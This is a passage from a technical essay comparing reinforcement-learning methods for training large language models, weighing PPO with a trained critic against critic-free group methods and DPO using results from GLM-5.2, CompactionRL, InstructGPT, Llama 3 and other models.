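Li, Hou and colleagues tested the method on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line:

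| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| SUPO (group comparison) | 61.8% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |
| CompactionRL without equal token weights | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| CompactionRL without the correction for later pieces | 63.0% | 22.5% |

CompactionRL beat SUPO, the group method, by 4.6 and 4.9 points. But removing the equal token weights lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.4 points, more than its lead over SUPO. The critic helps only if the rest of the training handles the pieces correctly, and the comparison with SUPO doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the critic.

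GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 63.5% for GLM-5.1, and 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 58.4%. Z.ai also changed the architecture and greatly expanded training on long contexts, so these gains can't be credited to PPO.

For its next model, GLM-5.3, Z.ai scaled up GLM-5.2's recipe, including SAO and the division into pieces, and used a larger and more varied set of tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both models have the same base. This is some evidence that the recipe still works with more training, but Z.ai hasn't separated the effect of the critic from that of the new tasks.

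### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic can accept all these results and still prefer group averages, because nearly every gain was reported by the people who proposed the method, mostly on small models. SP³O, privileged critics and RFPO were tested on Qwen models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The studies of SAO and CompactionRL used larger models, but they don't independently confirm each other because they share four authors, some of whom did the work as interns at Z.ai.

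The baselines are also a source of doubt, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with, as the comparisons of PPO and DPO showed. Ordinary GRPO looked far worse than SAO until Hou and colleagues gave it the same clipping rule. None of these studies reports how well a group method could perform if it used the critic's memory and computation for more responses or a larger policy.

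Group averages also did better than ordinary critics in most of the comparisons in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, and slightly better on the program task in Venkatraman and colleagues' tests. Even these researchers, who favour critics, acknowledge that the extra engineering and the success of critic-free methods have made critics hard to justify.

The case against a trained critic is strongest for short tasks with prompts that are easy to repeat, where a group of eight attempts gives a good baseline and little time is spent waiting. It is weaker for long agent runs, where attempts differ greatly in length and a second attempt may take hours or be impossible. Hou and colleagues similarly warn that their results may not carry over to smaller models, ordinary RLHF or tasks with shorter responses. A decisive test for long tasks would train two copies of a large model on the same runs with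 the same compute, one with a critic and the other with a well-tuned group method. Z.ai has not published such a comparison for GLM-5.2.

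## What the largest models were trained with

OpenAI showed in 2022, with InstructGPT, that PPO can work on models with more than 100 billion parameters. PPO's defenders also cite this record, because a failed run at that size wastes a great deal of money. Developers have since trained models of this size with DPO and with critic-free methods, so experience at this scale is no longer unique to PPO.

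### The published record

Five models show the range of methods. Sizes are total parameters, with the number active for each token in brackets where it is smaller:

| Model | Size | Method | Critic | Reference model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 175B | PPO | 6B | Yes | 6B reward model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 405B | DPO | None | Yes | Preference pairs |
| Tülu 3 405B (2025) | 405B | DPO, then PPO | Much smaller than the policy | Yes | Preference pairs, then answer checkers |
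| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744B (40B) | GRPO and a similar group method | None | Dropped for reasoning | Checkers, rules and reward models |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 744B (40B) | SAO, a version of PPO | Yes | None in SAO's loss | Task success |

Z.ai's README, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists all three models at 744 billion parameters, which Hou and colleagues round to 750 billion for GLM-5.2.

Whether a model has more than 100 billion parameters depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only the active ones, which are those used for a given token. InstructGPT and the two 405-billion-parameter models are dense, so they use every parameter for every token. The GLM models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. All parameters take up memory, but only the active ones add arithmetic. GLM-5.2's weights therefore take more than four times as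 much memory as InstructGPT's, while each token needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic. GLM-5.2 has well under 100 billion active parameters, and the only PPO models in the table with more than 100 billion are InstructGPT and Tülu 3 405B.

Other developers of models with more than 100 billion total parameters have mostly reported critic-free methods. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with GRPO, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes GRPO again. Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3-235B, MiniMax used CISPO for M1, and Moonshot AI used a group's average reward as the baseline for Kimi K2. For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance reported both VAPO, which has a critic, and DAPO, which doesn't.

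### How OpenAI fitted PPO around a 175-billion-parameter policy

OpenAI trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters, initialized a critic of the same size from it, and used both with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. By the earlier accounting, the four networks for the largest policy take about 3,260 GB, compared with 6,300 GB if all of them had 175 billion parameters. The critic accounts for about 3% of both the memory and the arithmetic, so the usual complaint about PPO, that the critic needs as much memory and computation as the policy, does not apply to the run that established PPO at this size.

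The small networks were chosen for stability as well as cost. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

OpenAI trained the largest policy on the same schedule as the smaller ones. The policy generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt over the whole run. The responses came in 500 batches of 512. OpenAI split each batch into eight parts and went through it once, which gives about 4,000 policy updates. Prompts and responses could each have up to 1,000 tokens.

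OpenAI also did some of its tuning on small models. It tested a range of weights for the pretraining text on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, then found that one value worked well at all three sizes. For the supervised models that PPO started from, it compared five learning rates at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters but only three at 175 billion.

The pretraining text turned out to matter most for the largest model. These are scores on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, when the prompt included a few examples:

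| Policy size | Supervised training only | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 6B | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| 175B | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |

With PPO alone, the largest model scored 14 points below its supervised counterpart, while the smaller models barely changed. On DROP, another reading test, the losses also grew with model size, but less sharply, from 2 to 4 to 8 points. PPO didn't start from exactly these supervised models, so it may not account for the whole difference. Still, the training that worked at 175 billion parameters combined PPO with ordinary language-model training, using eight passages of pretraining text for every response the policy wrote.

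The *Tulu 3* team also paired its 405-billion-parameter policy with a much smaller critic. Both dense PPO models in the table therefore avoided most of the memory and compute that a full-size critic would have needed. They are evidence that PPO works at this size with a small critic, but they don't show whether a larger one would have produced better policies.

### Why Meta chose DPO for Llama 3

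Meta used PPO in Llama 2 but DPO in Llama 3. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta also explored PPO for the newer models but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

A full-size critic for a 405-billion-parameter policy would take about 6,500 GB of memory during training. Meta could have avoided that with a small critic, as OpenAI did, but PPO would still have required more computation than the method Meta used, because it has to generate new text with the full policy after every batch.

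Meta's finding that DPO also performed better is more surprising, since the controlled comparisons described earlier usually put a well-tuned PPO slightly ahead. This may be because Meta's data was fresher than the fixed datasets in those comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators for tool use chose between two assistant messages with the same context, or edited one if both had major problems. Meta gave them harder tasks as Llama 3 improved, and also used earlier Llama 3 checkpoints to generate synthetic training data. Collecting data repeatedly in this way gives DPO some of the benefit of online training. Meta may also have tuned DPO more thoroughly than PPO. Its choice of DPO shows what suited its own pipeline, but is weaker evidence about the two algorithms in general.

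Meta also used reward models to select and filter the data for supervised training, although DPO doesn't need one to update the policy. This moved the reward models out of the training loop and into data preparation, where they could run once over stored text. In mathematics, Meta used them to remove solutions with faulty intermediate steps. For tool use, it skipped rejection sampling because it saw no gains on its benchmarks.

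DPO also saved work on long documents. Meta extended Llama 3's context from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens but used only short texts for DPO. This did not harm long-context performance as long as the supervised model already handled long texts well. Meta suspects this is because DPO used fewer updates than supervised training.

### GLM-5 without a critic, GLM-5.2 with one

Z.ai's two models have the same number of parameters, and Z.ai trained one with group averages and the other with a critic.

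*GLM-5* (2026) describes training on reasoning tasks using GRPO with groups of 32 responses. GRPO needs no critic, and Z.ai removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement, so this stage needed no reference model either. For coding and search agents, Z.ai subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A later stage for general conversation combined written rules, reward models that output a single score, and language models prompted to evaluate responses. The reward models gave more consistent signals than the prompted language models but were easier to exploit.

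Much of this training's stability came from measures unrelated to the choice of baseline. Generation and training use different software, which can give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical. Z.ai therefore compared the two probabilities for every token and left the token out of the update if one was more than twice the other. For instance, it would leave out a token with a probability of 0.30 in the training software and 0.10 in the generation software.

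The model's attention mechanism caused a related problem. For each token, it picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier entries and ignores the rest. Some fast versions of this operation don't always pick the same entries for the same input, and with them performance fell sharply after only a few training steps. A slightly slower version that always made the same selection fixed this. PPO would have run into both problems too.

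Z.ai ran generation and training on separate GPUs and periodically copied new weights from the training GPUs to the generation GPUs. It discarded attempts whose oldest tokens came from a policy that was too out of date. Generation used 8-bit precision to save time, and one generation setup spanned eight machines. The system could handle more than 1,000 agent attempts at once.

Coding agents run in isolated environments that can crash for reasons unrelated to the model, and removing a crashed attempt leaves its group incomplete. If more than half of the group was still valid, Z.ai filled the gaps with copies of the valid attempts. Otherwise it dropped the whole group. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of crashing, 57% of groups of eight would lose at least one attempt. A method that uses single attempts would lose only the attempts that crashed.

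GLM-5.2 then replaced the groups with single attempts and a critic. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, the model was first released to subscribers on 13 June 2026, four months after the GLM-5 report, and the weights followed on 16 June. In GLM-5's agent training, Z.ai had already combined groups with the clipping rule that stabilised SAO. Comparing GLM-5 with GLM-5.2 therefore comes closer to isolating the critic's effect than comparing any other pair of models in the table, although the architecture, context length and tasks also changed.

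GLM-5.2 may also be the first model in the table with a critic as large as the policy. In their smaller experiments, Hou and colleagues started both networks from the same model. If Z.ai did the same at full scale, the critic had 744 billion parameters and would have needed up to 11,900 GB for training, somewhat less with its attention layers frozen. GLM-5.2 would then be much stronger evidence than InstructGPT that training a full-size critic is practical.

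### Another developer's case for the critic

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for coding agents, also prefers PPO to GRPO, for three reasons. One is that the tools that run the agent may split a session into several training samples, for example when they shorten its context or hand part of the work to another agent. As with GLM-5.2, these samples begin from different text, which makes a group average hard to define.

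PPO can also penalise a single bad turn, such as a faulty tool call, without lowering the advantage of every other turn. Group methods can do this too if they normalise rewards turn by turn, but their baselines are noisier.

The remaining reason is that a critic can use information that the policy doesn't have. The report lists final rewards and test outcomes among its examples, but using them is risky. Under Venkatraman and colleagues' condition for privileged critics, the critic can't use the result of the attempt it is evaluating. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a bug, and the critic is told that this attempt succeeded. The critic can then predict a reward of 1, which makes the advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from its success.

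### A teacher in the reference model's place

Some of the newest pipelines have dropped the KL penalty during reinforcement learning but use something very similar afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* describes separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each trained with supervised examples and then GRPO. DeepSeek combines them through on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own responses and learns to match the experts' probabilities.

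GLM-5 ends with a similar stage, meant to restore skills that later training had weakened. The teachers are saved versions of the model from earlier stages. The advantage of each token is

$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Training therefore makes a token more likely when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the policy does. The formula uses the same log-ratio as PPO's KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and the teacher in place of the reference model.

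Every token gets its own signal, so the method needs neither a critic nor a group of responses. Z.ai therefore reduced the group size to one and used batches of 1,024. The method saves fewer networks than it appears to, because the teachers still have to process every response. A pipeline described as having no reference model may therefore run several frozen models at a later stage.

### What a list of successes can prove

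Each row of the table shows that a method worked at least once, with one developer's data, rewards and tuning. This answers the objection that PPO is too unwieldy for very large models. It doesn't show that PPO is better than the alternatives, because the rows differ in almost everything, not just the algorithm. For example, InstructGPT learned from human comparisons of fairly short answers, while GLM-5.2 learned from the outcomes of long agent runs.

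The record also leaves out most failures. A developer who tried PPO, gave up and released a model trained with GRPO may never mention the attempt, and failed GRPO runs may also go unreported.

Smaller experiments with matched data are better evidence about quality, but they also have limits. In *CompactionRL*, for example, Li and colleagues warn that the gains don't consistently carry over when an agent works in a single context without summaries. Their evidence for PPO therefore applies mainly to agents that will also summarise their work when deployed.

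### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the algorithms behind their current models. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT, described an extra reward signal for PPO in the GPT-4 report, and used PPO again in its 2024 work on rule-based rewards. People often infer from these publications that OpenAI still uses PPO, and sometimes that its competitors do too, but the publications don't establish either.

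The inference about OpenAI is reasonable but weak. Z.ai switched from a critic-free method to PPO in about four months, and Meta switched from PPO to DPO between two generations of Llama, so a developer's choice in 2024 is a poor guide to its choice in 2026. OpenAI's papers are even weaker evidence of what Anthropic and Google use.

The missing information also biases the table towards companies that publish their weights and methods. A survey of open models understates PPO's importance if the closed developers all use it and overstates it if they have all moved to group methods, and these cases can't be distinguished by counting published reports.

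### Whether PPO is still the default

"Default" can mean what the leading developers use, what software supports, or what researchers compare new methods against. Among developers that publish their methods, PPO was an obvious starting point in 2022 but isn't one now. Critic-free methods are more common among the large reasoning models listed above, and developers who have returned to a critic feel the need to explain why.

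Software support is less clear evidence. Both verl and OpenRLHF now offer critic-free methods alongside PPO. For fine-tuning GLM-5 models, Z.ai's README recommends slime, which Z.ai uses itself, and ms-swift, which supports supervised training, PPO and GRPO. Offering both PPO and GRPO doesn't make either one the default. The list of methods a library supports, including the lists for TRL and NVIDIA's NeMo RL, is also little evidence of how often people use each one.

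Recent papers on agents often use GRPO as the baseline. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates up to 14.4% higher than GRPO's on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and up to 22.2% higher on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. Its method estimates the value of each step without a critic, by linking attempts that pass through the same state and using their results. *StraTA* (2026) calls PPO a classical method and describes group-based training as particularly well suited to language-model agents.

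Even research on critics now uses GRPO as a baseline. *Li²SAO* proposes a way to start SAO's critic with less compute, and reports its results as the difference from GRPO's. These papers are only examples, and the usual baseline differs between fields. Papers on preference losses usually compare against DPO, and *CompactionRL* builds directly on PPO.

### Habit, code and experience

The best direct evidence of habit comes from OpenAI's early work. OpenAI reused its summarisation procedure for InstructGPT. It also started the final reward model from a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on public language tasks, "mostly for historical reasons", even though other starting points gave similar results. A team with a working recipe may reasonably keep such details, since retesting each one at 175 billion parameters would be expensive.

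Other groups copied the recipe, and a team that had worked through PPO's implementation details would lose some of the benefit of that work by switching. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it mattered, because developers rarely say they chose an algorithm out of familiarity.

Z.ai adopted a critic for GLM-5.2 despite having recent experience with critic-free training and working code for it, so habit is a poor explanation for the choice. GLM-5 was trained with group averages, and Zhenyu Hou and Yujiang Li, who led the SAO paper, are also credited on the GLM-5 report. Existing software may have made the change easier, since slime, Z.ai's general framework for reinforcement learning, lets developers customise how each task generates and collects attempts. Interconnects calls slime very popular, so other teams may be able to make the same switch without building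 a new training system.
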